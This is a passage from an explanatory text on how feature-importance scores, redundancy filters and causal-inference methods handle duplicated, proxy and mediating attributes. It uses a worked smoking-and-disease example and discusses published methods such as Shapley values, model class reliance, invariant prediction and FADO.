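For nearest neighbours, changing one copy produces a case halfway between the two kinds of case in the data, so the prediction falls to 0.5. If the table contained A three times, a case with one copy changed would still be closest to the cases with three 1s, so the prediction would not change and all three copies would score 0.

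With a neural network, the result can depend on the random starting weights. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The weights of identical inputs receive identical adjustments, so any difference between their starting values remains after training.

These explanations all correctly describe how their models use the copies, and the equal scores under naive Bayes can even help an analyst notice double counting. But the tree's score of 0.30 for A is not evidence that A matters more than its copy.

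### What importance scores do with copies

Now suppose someone predicts disease from smoking alone, which the table records twice. Smoking explains 1 unit of the disease's variance of 3.

| Score | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, using variance explained | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reduction in tree impurity | Depends on ties | Depends on ties |

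Leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero because either can replace the other. Removing both would raise the error variance by 1, so an analyst who deleted every attribute with a score of zero would lose all the information about smoking. Scoring the two copies as a group avoids this mistake.

With Shapley values, whichever copy joins the set first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each receives 0.5 on average.

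Tree impurity measures how mixed the outcomes are within a decision tree's branches, and an attribute's score is the total reduction in impurity from splits on it. Raskutti and colleagues describe two identical yes-or-no attributes that each determine the outcome. Splitting on either reduces impurity equally, so the software picks one by some rule or at random. A single tree gives the whole score to that attribute, while a forest of randomised trees can give some to both.

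One generator in the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues contained pairs of nearly identical attributes. With 500 cases, leave-one-out gave the six relevant attributes low scores, similar in scale to those of the twelve noise attributes. Raskutti and colleagues list the near-copies as causally irrelevant, which is questionable because both members of each pair appear in the equation for the outcome. If the equation is read causally, changing either member would change the outcome.

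Sharing credit might seem to solve the problem of the mediated cause as well. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes X₃, and X₃ causes the outcome. Leave-one-out gives X₁ a score of zero, but its Shapley value is positive because it helps whenever the attributes after it are missing. Applying the same calculation to the tobacco example divides the 2.5 units of variance that the four attributes explain together:

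| Attribute | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | True effect on disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough (S) | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Lung damage (M) | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Smoking (X) | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Stained fingers (F) | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

Shapley values give smoking some credit, but they also give some to stained fingers. A positive Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether an attribute is a mediated cause or a proxy, and neither does a leave-one-out score of zero.

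A variant called MinShap uses an attribute's smallest contribution to any set, instead of its average contribution. In the simulation with chains, it gave no importance to the attributes earlier in each chain, even though they affect the outcome. In another simulation, each relevant attribute had a closely correlated proxy, and MinShap scored every attribute zero. A relevant attribute adds little once its proxy is known, and taking the minimum of noisy estimates reduced that small amount to zero.

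### A redundancy filter step by step

Some methods remove redundant attributes before anyone fits a model. Yu and Liu (2004), in *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy*, argue that looking for relevant attributes is not enough when a table has hundreds or thousands of them. They separate the search for relevant attributes from the removal of redundant ones. Their fast correlation-based filter (FCBF) works as follows:

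1. Score each attribute by its association with the outcome, drop those below a chosen threshold, and sort the rest from highest to lowest.
2. Keep the attribute at the top. Remove any attribute below it that is at least as strongly associated with the kept attribute as with the outcome.
3. Move to the next surviving attribute and repeat step 2 until the list ends.

The filter normally measures association by *symmetrical uncertainty*, which is twice the information gain between two variables divided by the sum of their entropies. It ranges from 0 to 1. If we use squared correlation instead in the tobacco example, the sorted list is cough (0.75), lung damage (0.67), smoking (0.33) and stained fingers (0.17).

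| Kept attribute | Attribute compared | Association between the two | Compared attribute's association with disease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | Lung damage | 0.50 | 0.67 | Stays |
| Cough | Smoking | 0.25 | 0.33 | Stays |
| Cough | Stained fingers | 0.13 | 0.17 | Stays |
| Lung damage | Smoking | 0.50 | 0.33 | Removed |
| Lung damage | Stained fingers | 0.25 | 0.17 | Removed |

The filter keeps cough and lung damage, the only attributes needed for the best prediction. It removes smoking, even though smoking is the root cause and cough is a symptom. If nobody had recorded lung damage, the filter would keep cough and smoking and remove only stained fingers.

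The rule works here because the correlation between any two variables in the tobacco example is the product of the correlations along the path between them. Smoking's correlation with disease is its correlation with lung damage multiplied by a number below 1. Smoking is therefore more strongly correlated with lung damage than with disease, so the filter must remove smoking. Lung damage and cough lie on opposite sides of disease, so each is more strongly correlated with disease than with the other, and the filter must keep both.

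In other systems, comparing attributes in pairs can remove one that is not redundant. Suppose Y = A + B + noise, where A and B each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the noise has variance 4. Each cause has a squared correlation of 0.43 with Y and 0.64 with the other cause, so the filter keeps whichever comes first in the list and removes the other. Although A and B overlap, each has an effect of 1 on Y, and including both raises R-squared from 0.43 to 0.47.

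### Spreading credit across correlated genes

A filter that keeps one attribute from a correlated group may keep the wrong one. The same can happen with the sparse linear model that Chen and colleagues used to search 1,000 genes for the 40 behind a simulated drug response. On average, a random ranking would place four of those 40 in every hundred genes.

The sparse model was *lasso*, a linear regression that minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. For two identical genes, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same penalty, so lasso does not favour splitting the weight between them. *Elastic net*, the alternative they tried, also penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it does favour splitting the weight.

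Attribution can also spread credit between correlated attributes after the model has been fitted. Chen and colleagues consider a model that returns x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each attribute has mean 0 and variance 1, and score the attributes for a case in which all three equal 1. If the attributes are independent, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are jointly normal with correlation ρ, their observational Shapley values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.8 these are 2.4 and 2.6, although the model's weights are still 2 and 3.

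Even the interventional scores for lasso found more true genes than a random ranking would. Observational scores for lasso and interventional scores for elastic net, which both spread the credit, did better and were about equally successful. Calculating the observational scores took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

Suppose only one of two nearly identical genes influences the drug response. Lasso may keep the other one, and then the true gene gets an interventional score of zero and falls to the bottom of the ranking. Sharing the credit between them moves both genes up, so the search is more likely to include the true gene but also includes the one with no effect. Chen and colleagues recommend sharing credit for choosing genes to test further. Laboratory tests can then show which of the two influences the response, which the ranking can't.

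### The range of importance across good models

Lasso and elastic net can make similar predictions while relying on different genes. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose examining every model that predicts nearly as well as a chosen reference model. They use three quantities:

- *Model reliance* is a model's average error after scrambling an attribute, divided by its error before. A value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error.
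- The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a chosen type whose average error exceeds that of the reference model by no more than ε.
- *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in that set.

Model reliance is permutation importance written as a ratio. Fisher and colleagues show that, for a linear model with squared error, it can be calculated from the weights, the covariances and the error. In the earlier model that predicts disease from two copies of smoking, with weights w and 1 − w, every choice of w gives the same predictions on real cases and an error variance of 2. The reliance on the first copy is 1 + w², so it is 1 if the model ignores that copy, 1.25 if the weights are equal, and 2 if the model uses only that copy. With weights of 2 and −1, it is 5. The range therefore has no upper limit unless someone restricts the weights.

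The same formula gives the ranges for the full tobacco example. The reference model is (M + S)/2, with an error variance of 0.50, and the Rashomon set contains all linear models with an error variance of at most 0.55.

| Attribute | Reliance of the best predictor | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough (S) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Lung damage (M) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| Smoking (X) | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.40 |
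| Stained fingers (F) | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.22 |

(A value slightly below 1 means that scrambling the attribute would slightly improve that particular model.)

If the highest value is low, Fisher and colleagues say, no good model of that type depends much on the attribute, so a modeller can discard it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is high, every good model of that type depends on it substantially. If the range is wide, the importance found in one model may result from the choice of that model, and another analyst whose model predicts equally well could report a very different importance. Lung damage has a wide range here because smoking and cough can partly replace it.

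Cough has the highest minimum reliance, so every model in the set relies on it heavily, yet it has no effect on the disease. A high minimum shows that an attribute has no good substitute in the table. Studying all the good models removes the influence of choosing one, but they all still come from the same joint distribution.

Fisher and colleagues hope that some models in the set will rely on an attribute as much as the process that generated the data does. If so, the range would contain the true process's reliance on that attribute. For disease, the true equation contains only lung damage, with a weight of 1. A model with the same weights has an error variance of 1, and including cough improves the predictions so much that this model falls outside the set.

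They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the model, so they studied models that predicted its scores from public criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They conclude that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This assumes that at least one good model of the type they studied relies on these attributes as much as COMPAS does. The conclusion concerns how COMPAS produces its scores, not what causes people to reoffend.

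For correlated attributes, Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance, which scrambles an attribute's values only among cases that match on the other attributes. For example, if a model predicts promotion from age and wealth, someone might ask how much it relies on information that only wealth provides. When two attributes are exact copies, the conditional reliance is always 1, because matching cases on one copy leaves nothing in the other to scramble. The ordinary range shows that good models can use either copy, and the conditional value shows that both are never needed.

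These ranges can be difficult to compute, and Fisher and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved for neural networks. The ranges also depend on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance scores calculated across a Rashomon set are unstable when the data change. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends this work to data with unobserved confounders.

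A simpler approach is to count how often each attribute appears in near-optimal models that use only a few attributes. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) gives an example in which such models used attribute 599 in place of attribute 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests they were almost interchangeable. An analyst who looked only at the best model would have seen one of them and might have dismissed the other.

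### Where the data cannot separate the attributes

Analysts can use redundancy detection to find attributes that the data separate poorly or not at all, and causal claims about those attributes need other evidence. More data may be enough to estimate separate weights for attributes that are strongly correlated, but not for exact copies. If two attributes in a linear regression have a squared correlation of 0.99, estimating either weight takes about 100 times as many cases as it would take to reach the same precision if they were uncorrelated.

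Even precise weights would not distinguish a mediated cause from a proxy. To do that, someone has to change the attribute and observe the outcome, or know enough about how the attribute arises to rule out one of the two. If the suspected reason for the redundancy is instead that two columns record the same quantity, the table's documentation may show this.

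## What has to be added to get from a model to causes

Besides experiments and knowledge of how an attribute arises, researchers have used both data collected under varied conditions and methods trained on simulated causal systems. Each of these additions lets researchers answer some causal questions if its assumptions hold.

### Adjustment with a causal graph

An analyst who knows the causal graph can often calculate an intervention effect from observations alone. The method, *adjustment*, compares people who differ in one attribute while holding certain others fixed. Including an attribute in a linear regression holds it fixed. The table gives the weights that different regressions would produce in the tobacco example with unlimited data.

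| Effect wanted | Attributes in the regression | Weight found | True effect | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Smoking | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Smoking | Smoking, lung damage | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lung damage | Lung damage, smoking | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lung damage | Lung damage, smoking, cough | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Stained fingers | Stained fingers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Stained fingers | Stained fingers, smoking | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

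Adding the extra attribute improves the fit every time. It corrects the weight for stained fingers, but for smoking and lung damage it replaces a correct weight with a wrong one. The analyst therefore has to use the graph, not the fit, to choose a regression.

Judea Pearl's *back-door criterion* gives the rule. To find the effect of an attribute A on the outcome, the analyst holds fixed a set of other attributes that meets two conditions:

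- It includes nothing that A affects.
- It blocks every path between A and the outcome that begins with an arrow into A.

A set of variables blocks a path if it includes a variable on the path that is not a collider. It also blocks a path if it leaves out a collider on the path and everything that collider affects. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes such sets as generalising the principle that one must condition on the common causes of two variables.

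No arrow points into smoking, so estimating its effect on disease requires no adjustment, and the regression must leave out lung damage because smoking affects it. Likewise, a regression estimating the effect of lung damage must leave out cough, because lung damage affects it. Stained fingers are connected to disease by the path F ← X → M → Y, and holding smoking fixed blocks that path. The arrow from disease to cough is direct and can't be blocked, so no regression on these attributes gives the correct effect of cough on disease. The graph shows that this effect is zero, because no path of arrows leads from cough to disease.

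With Z for the attributes held fixed, the adjustment formula is

average of Y under do(A = a) = Σ_z (average of Y when A = a and Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The probabilities P(Z = z) come from the whole population, not just from the people with A = a. For example, people with F = 2 have an average disease level of 1, because they smoke more than most. But among people who smoke an amount x, the average disease level is x, no matter how stained their fingers are. Averaging x over the whole population gives 0, so painting everyone's fingers to F = 2 would leave average disease at 0.

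The formula works only if the graph is right, the table includes the attributes in Z, and each value of A occurs alongside each value of Z. If the table included neither smoking nor lung damage, we could not find the effect of stained fingers by adjustment.

### When a partial dependence plot shows an intervention effect

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one attribute. The software sets that attribute to the same value in every case, leaves the other attributes as they are, and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for other values.

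Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that this calculation is the adjustment formula with the model's prediction in place of the true average. The plot therefore estimates an intervention effect if the model predicts well and the remaining attributes satisfy the back-door criterion. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), a paper about manipulating such plots, gives the same back-door condition.

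For a linear model, the slope of the plot is the attribute's weight. The best predictor in the tobacco example is (M + S)/2, but only its plot for stained fingers is a valid estimate of an effect. That plot is flat, which is correct because stained fingers have no effect, and the other attributes (smoking, lung damage and cough) satisfy the criterion. For each of those three, the remaining attributes fail the criterion. The plot for smoking is also flat, although smoking has an effect of 1, because the model holds lung damage fixed.

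Accuracy matters more when the back-door condition holds. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome from three uniformly distributed attributes, using an equation with a squared term and a product of two attributes. A linear model was too simple, and a random forest overfitted the data. A support vector machine, which had low error on both training and test data, produced the plots closest to the true ones.

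*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show *natural direct effects* on a model's output, which are the effects of changing one input while the others keep their existing values. It also proposes a *total dependence plot*, in which the other attributes respond as they would in the world. Drawing one requires a causal model of the attributes. For the predictor (M + S)/2, raising smoking by 1 would raise lung damage and cough by 1 each, and therefore the prediction by 1, which matches smoking's true effect on disease. The total effects of lung damage and stained fingers on the prediction also match their true effects on disease. The total effect of cough does not, because raising cough by 1 raises the prediction by 0.5 without making anyone more ill.

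### Attributions that use causal knowledge

*Causal Shapley Values* applies the same idea to attribution. The value of a set of attributes is the average prediction after someone sets those attributes in the world and the others respond. If all four of a person's attributes equal 2, the prediction (M + S)/2 is also 2. The table shows three ways to divide this prediction among the attributes.

| Attribute | Interventional Shapley value | Causal, if smoking is the root | Causal, if lung damage is the root |
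|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Lung damage | 1 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Stained fingers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cough | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If smoking is the root, causal Shapley values credit it for its indirect influence and give nothing to stained fingers. Neither kind of ordinary Shapley value can be relied on to do both. If lung damage is the root, smoking gets no credit, even though the records and the model are the same. Cough gets some credit in both cases because the method explains the prediction, which depends on cough. According to the paper, each contribution is meant to estimate an attribute's total effect on the target. That estimate can be wrong when the inputs include a symptom of the outcome, as with cough.

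The method lets the user supply a partial causal order, such as season before weather, instead of a complete causal graph. The user also states whether dependence between attributes at the same level comes from a hidden common cause or from the attributes influencing each other. Setting one attribute changes the others only in the second case. The remaining probabilities come from the training data.

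"Causal Shapley Values" illustrates this with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. One day in October 2012 and one in December had temperatures of about 13 °C and similar predicted rentals. Interventional Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, which makes sense because 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. This relies on the uncontroversial assumption that season affects the weather, but few medical datasets have such an obvious causal order.

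A more recent method requires more causal knowledge. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign credit to the arrows of a causal graph, so the user must supply every arrow between the attributes. An analyst can then change what smoking passes on to lung damage without changing what it passes on elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also require that an attribute be credited only for the part of its influence that does not come from other attributes. In the tobacco example, lung damage equals smoking plus noise, so it would be credited only for the noise. They say they aim to explain individual predictions, and they do not claim to estimate causal effects in a population.

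*CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026), short for "causal attribution score", scores effects on the outcome itself. The user lists possible actions, each with a baseline level and a target level. The value of a set of actions is the average outcome that people with a given profile would have if those actions were at their target levels and the rest were at baseline. Shapley's formula divides the total effect among the actions, and the method converts the results into shares.

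This requires several assumptions besides the list of actions. People with the same profile who did and did not receive an action must be comparable, every relevant combination of actions must occur, and the outcome observed under an action must be the one that imposing that action would produce. The user must also specify whether one person's treatment can affect another person. If these assumptions hold, the data determine the effects, and CAS only divides them up.

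In a simulation with three interacting actions, the shares CAS assigned had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a method that considered one action at a time. The advantage disappeared when the actions' effects simply added together. The comparison supports the way CAS divides a joint effect, but it does not test whether the effects could be found without the assumptions.

### Randomisation

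Random assignment removes every arrow into the attribute because chance alone determines its value. This leaves no back-door paths, even through causes nobody has thought of, so the researcher does not need to know the rest of the graph.

A randomised trial identifies the effect of only the attribute it randomises. Suppose a trial assigned smoking at random and recorded lung damage and disease. In the tobacco system, lung damage causes disease. In the alternative system from the earlier explanation of faithfulness, smoking causes disease directly and disease helps to cause lung damage. Both systems would give the same trial data, since nothing causes smoking in either. The trial would correctly show that smoking has an effect of 1, but the effect of lung damage could still be 1 or 0. Someone could choose between the systems by assuming faithfulness, but the trial would not justify that assumption.

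Readers could easily overlook this limit, as one dataset used by Georgiades and Varnava shows. It comes from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered some unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Georgiades and Varnava estimated how the bonus's effect varied between people and ranked the attributes that explained the variation. Having exactly one dependent ranked second, but only thirteenth as a predictor of how long people stayed unemployed.

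The experiment randomised the bonus, not the number of dependents. The ranking therefore shows which people the bonus appeared to affect differently, and Georgiades and Varnava say that it does not give the effect of changing such an attribute. Even the description of who responded is uncertain. For the typical person they selected, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main analysis but averaged −0.155 over five repetitions with different random splits and models, with a standard deviation of 0.120.

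The other dataset comes from a survey and concerns eligibility for a retirement savings plan. Its causal estimate depends on the assumption that people with the same recorded income, age and other attributes were comparable whether or not they were eligible. Surveying more people would make the estimate more precise, but it would not make the assumption more likely to be true.

### Data from varied environments

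Sometimes nobody can run a trial, but data are available from several hospitals, towns or periods. Nastl and Hardt asked whether causes predict better in new places. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, instead use the stability of predictions to find causes. If nobody intervenes on the outcome itself, its distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when other variables change.

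Their procedure tests every set of attributes to see whether its relationship with the outcome is the same in all environments, then keeps only the attributes that appear in every set that passes. Suppose the tobacco data come from two towns that differ only in their air, and dust in the second town raises everyone's lung damage by 1.

| Attributes held fixed | Average disease, first town | Average disease, dusty town | Same? |
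|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | No |
| Smoking | X | X + 1 | No |
| Cough | 0.75S | 0.75S + 0.25 | No |
| Lung damage | M | M | Yes |
| Lung damage and cough | (M + S)/2 | (M + S)/2 | Yes |

Every set that includes lung damage passes, and every set without it fails. The procedure therefore returns lung damage alone, the correct direct cause. It excludes cough even though the predictor (M + S)/2 works equally well in both towns. An analyst who only looked for a predictor that stayed accurate everywhere might have kept cough.

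The analyst need not know what differed between the towns, and the procedure does not assume faithfulness. But the environments must differ in a useful way. If the towns had differed only in how much people smoked, both smoking alone and lung damage alone would have passed. These sets share no attribute, so the procedure would have returned nothing. It also identifies nothing when the environments are identical, and Peters and colleagues show that with Gaussian data every set then passes.

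Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data on gene activity, some of it collected after other genes had been switched off. The activity of one gene varied more under these interventions than in the observational data. After accounting for a second gene's activity, they found no significant difference. That makes the second gene a plausible causal predictor, but a test can also miss a difference if the sample is too small.

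The requirement that nobody intervenes on the outcome is hard to meet in medicine. If two hospitals treated asthmatics differently, the relationship between asthma and survival would differ between them. If the records omitted treatment, this would amount to a change in the equation for the outcome. The method also mainly covers cases where no hidden variable influences the outcome.

### Systems that adapt to any change

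Good decisions after the world changes might also show that a model contains causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for agents, meaning systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. The result covers classification and regression, where the action is a prediction.

An agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected result falls short of the best possible one. If an agent has zero regret after every change of a certain type, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the result. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

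Decisions can reveal causes. Suppose a doctor must treat everyone in a town or no one, and treatment is worthwhile if more than half of them have a disease. If everyone smoked, 70% would be ill, and if nobody smoked, 20% would be. An intervention makes a random share of people smoke and stops the rest from smoking. A doctor who knows this share and decides perfectly will switch to treating everyone when it passes 60%, because at that point half the town would be ill (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%).

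A second intervention gives the disease to a random share of people and stops everyone smoking. The decision now switches at 37.5%. An observer who knew only the two switching points could work out both risks, and from them the effect of smoking. The proof uses such switching points to recover the whole causal model.

The theorem has strict conditions:

- The agent must perform well after every *local intervention* on every variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant.
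- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine the result.
- The best decision must depend on how the variables are distributed.

Even then, the theorem allows rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes only how widely an outcome varies and not its average.

High accuracy on new cases from the same hospital does not meet any part of the first condition. Richens and Everitt note that a system trained only on such data could not meet it without further assumptions. They also prove that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret. Having such a model and achieving low regret are therefore equivalent, and demonstrating the required performance would be about as difficult as establishing the causal model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full graph.

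*General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. It proves, for instance, that an agent can choose the actions with the best immediate results without learning how those actions change the state of the world.

### Training on simulated causes

FADO, the method from the preprint by Flaxman and colleagues, replaces an explicit graph with training on simulated systems. They generated many artificial causal systems from 11 families, including linear, nonlinear and confounded ones. For each system, they produced a table of observations and calculated the true effect of every attribute. They then trained a neural network to predict the effects from the table alone. The simulated systems act as a prior, an initial assumption about which causal structures are likely.

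An attribute's effect is the change in the average outcome when the attribute is moved from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects over 500 new simulated systems of each type.

| Type of system | FADO | SHAP | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise, 5 attributes | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
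| Linear, non-Gaussian noise, 13 attributes | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Random neural networks | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

SHAP scores low, as expected, because it measures contributions to a prediction. LiNGAM does best where its assumptions hold and much worse elsewhere. FADO does well across a wider range of conditions, but less well with Gaussian noise and hidden confounders, where several different sets of effects fit the observations.

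A method can do well on average over simulated systems without being able to tell which system produced the data. For example, a method that always gave the average effects of the five equivalent tobacco systems would still have a correlation of 0.46 with the true effects across the five, because lung damage is a cause in more of the systems than stained fingers are. FADO's correlation of 0.79 when the noise is Gaussian therefore does not show that it can distinguish equivalent systems.

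FADO's success also depends on how closely the data resemble the systems it was trained on. Flaxman and colleagues standardise the attributes, so FADO cannot infer causal order from increasing variances, but it may still use other patterns in the simulations. They tested it on real attributes with simulated outcomes and added columns that had no effect. FADO estimated almost no effect for columns of pure noise. For proxies, its average error without hidden confounding ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, depending on how they simulated the outcome. A linear regression that included the true causes had an error of less than 0.02. The preprint's claim that FADO reduces the effects of proxies to zero is therefore too strong.

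FADO did worse in a test with real outcomes. In a marketing trial, a retailer randomly chose which customers received an email and recorded whether they visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added several misleading columns to the data, including a "leak", a copy of the outcome with some noise. They defined success as matching the trial's estimate for the email and giving the misleading columns effects near zero. FADO failed on both the email and the leak. It estimated the email's effect at −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.09, and the leak's at 1.03, although changing the leak could not make anyone visit the website. Flaxman and colleagues attribute the low estimate for the email to FADO's tendency to shrink effects.

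On 124 real randomised trials without added columns, FADO's estimates of the treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the differences in average outcome between the treated and untreated groups. CausalPFN, a similar method that is told which column is the treatment, reached 0.96. But randomisation had already removed confounding, so anyone who knew which column was the treatment could calculate the correct answer from the same table. The result shows that FADO can often recover a simple comparison without being told which one to make, but it is much weaker evidence of how FADO would perform on hospital records, where that comparison would be misleading.

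Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking attributes but acknowledge that it does not estimate effect sizes accurately. Its uncertainty estimates are useful for ranking. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave intervals that were not reliable as probabilities, but the attributes with the widest intervals tended to have the largest errors.

### Scientific explanations from machine learning

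In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, the philosopher Buijsman argues that machine learning can produce explanations of the world. He takes explaining a phenomenon to mean identifying its causes and how it would have differed if they had been different. He thinks models built for causal inference can provide such explanations, but he is much more doubtful about ordinary predictive models.

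Purpose-built models can help to learn a causal graph and to estimate the strength of its arrows. For estimating strength, Buijsman describes *double machine learning*. One model predicts the outcome from the attributes the analyst wants to hold fixed, and another predicts the suspected cause from the same attributes. The analyst then measures how the two models' prediction errors vary together. Flexible models help here because they can handle many attributes and complicated relationships.

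In the tobacco example, double machine learning with smoking held fixed gives lung damage its correct effect of 1. Holding cough fixed as well gives 0.5, as ordinary regression does. The method improves the estimate once someone has chosen which attributes to hold fixed, but it doesn't choose them. Buijsman's own example, a study of how chemical dispersants affect the breakdown of oil spills, also began with a causal graph.

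Learning the graph from data would remove the need to supply one, but the results Buijsman reports are discouraging. When a method based on competing neural networks was run 100 times on the same dataset, it found one true arrow in 54 runs and reversed it in 35, and it included one false arrow in 95 runs. Buijsman still concludes that causes and effect sizes can be found "using nothing but machine learning and the right data". That claim is too strong if the right data are only observations, as the five tobacco systems show. It also fits poorly with his view that causal conclusions always require causal assumptions and that intervention is the only sure way to identify causes.

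Buijsman's argument is more convincing about predictive models. One of his examples is PkANN, which reproduces simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe with less than 1% error. Others have said that PkANN explains why matter in our universe is distributed as it is. Buijsman replies that it only calculates values more quickly, and that the explanation comes from the physical laws in the original simulations.

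He sees more promise in methods that extract a small set of structural equations from a neural network. In one experiment, researchers used equations with at most two intermediate variables to describe how the language model Alpaca determined whether a price fell within a given range. The equations matched the model's behaviour in 85% of test cases. But such equations describe the model, so those extracted from a network trained on the pneumonia records would still represent asthma as lowering the risk of death.

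Buijsman attributes that result to an unrecorded confounder, the level of medical care. If care was instead a mediator, an analyst who wanted asthma's total effect under existing practice should not hold care fixed. To find out how asthmatics would fare with less care, the analyst would need records of treatment and of anything else that influenced both treatment and survival, such as how ill each patient was on arrival.

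Buijsman doubts that adding more attributes to a predictive model would be enough to reveal causes, because the model contains no information about the causal relations between its inputs. He therefore treats extracted equations as candidate explanations, which researchers would have to refine with tests that involve interventions.
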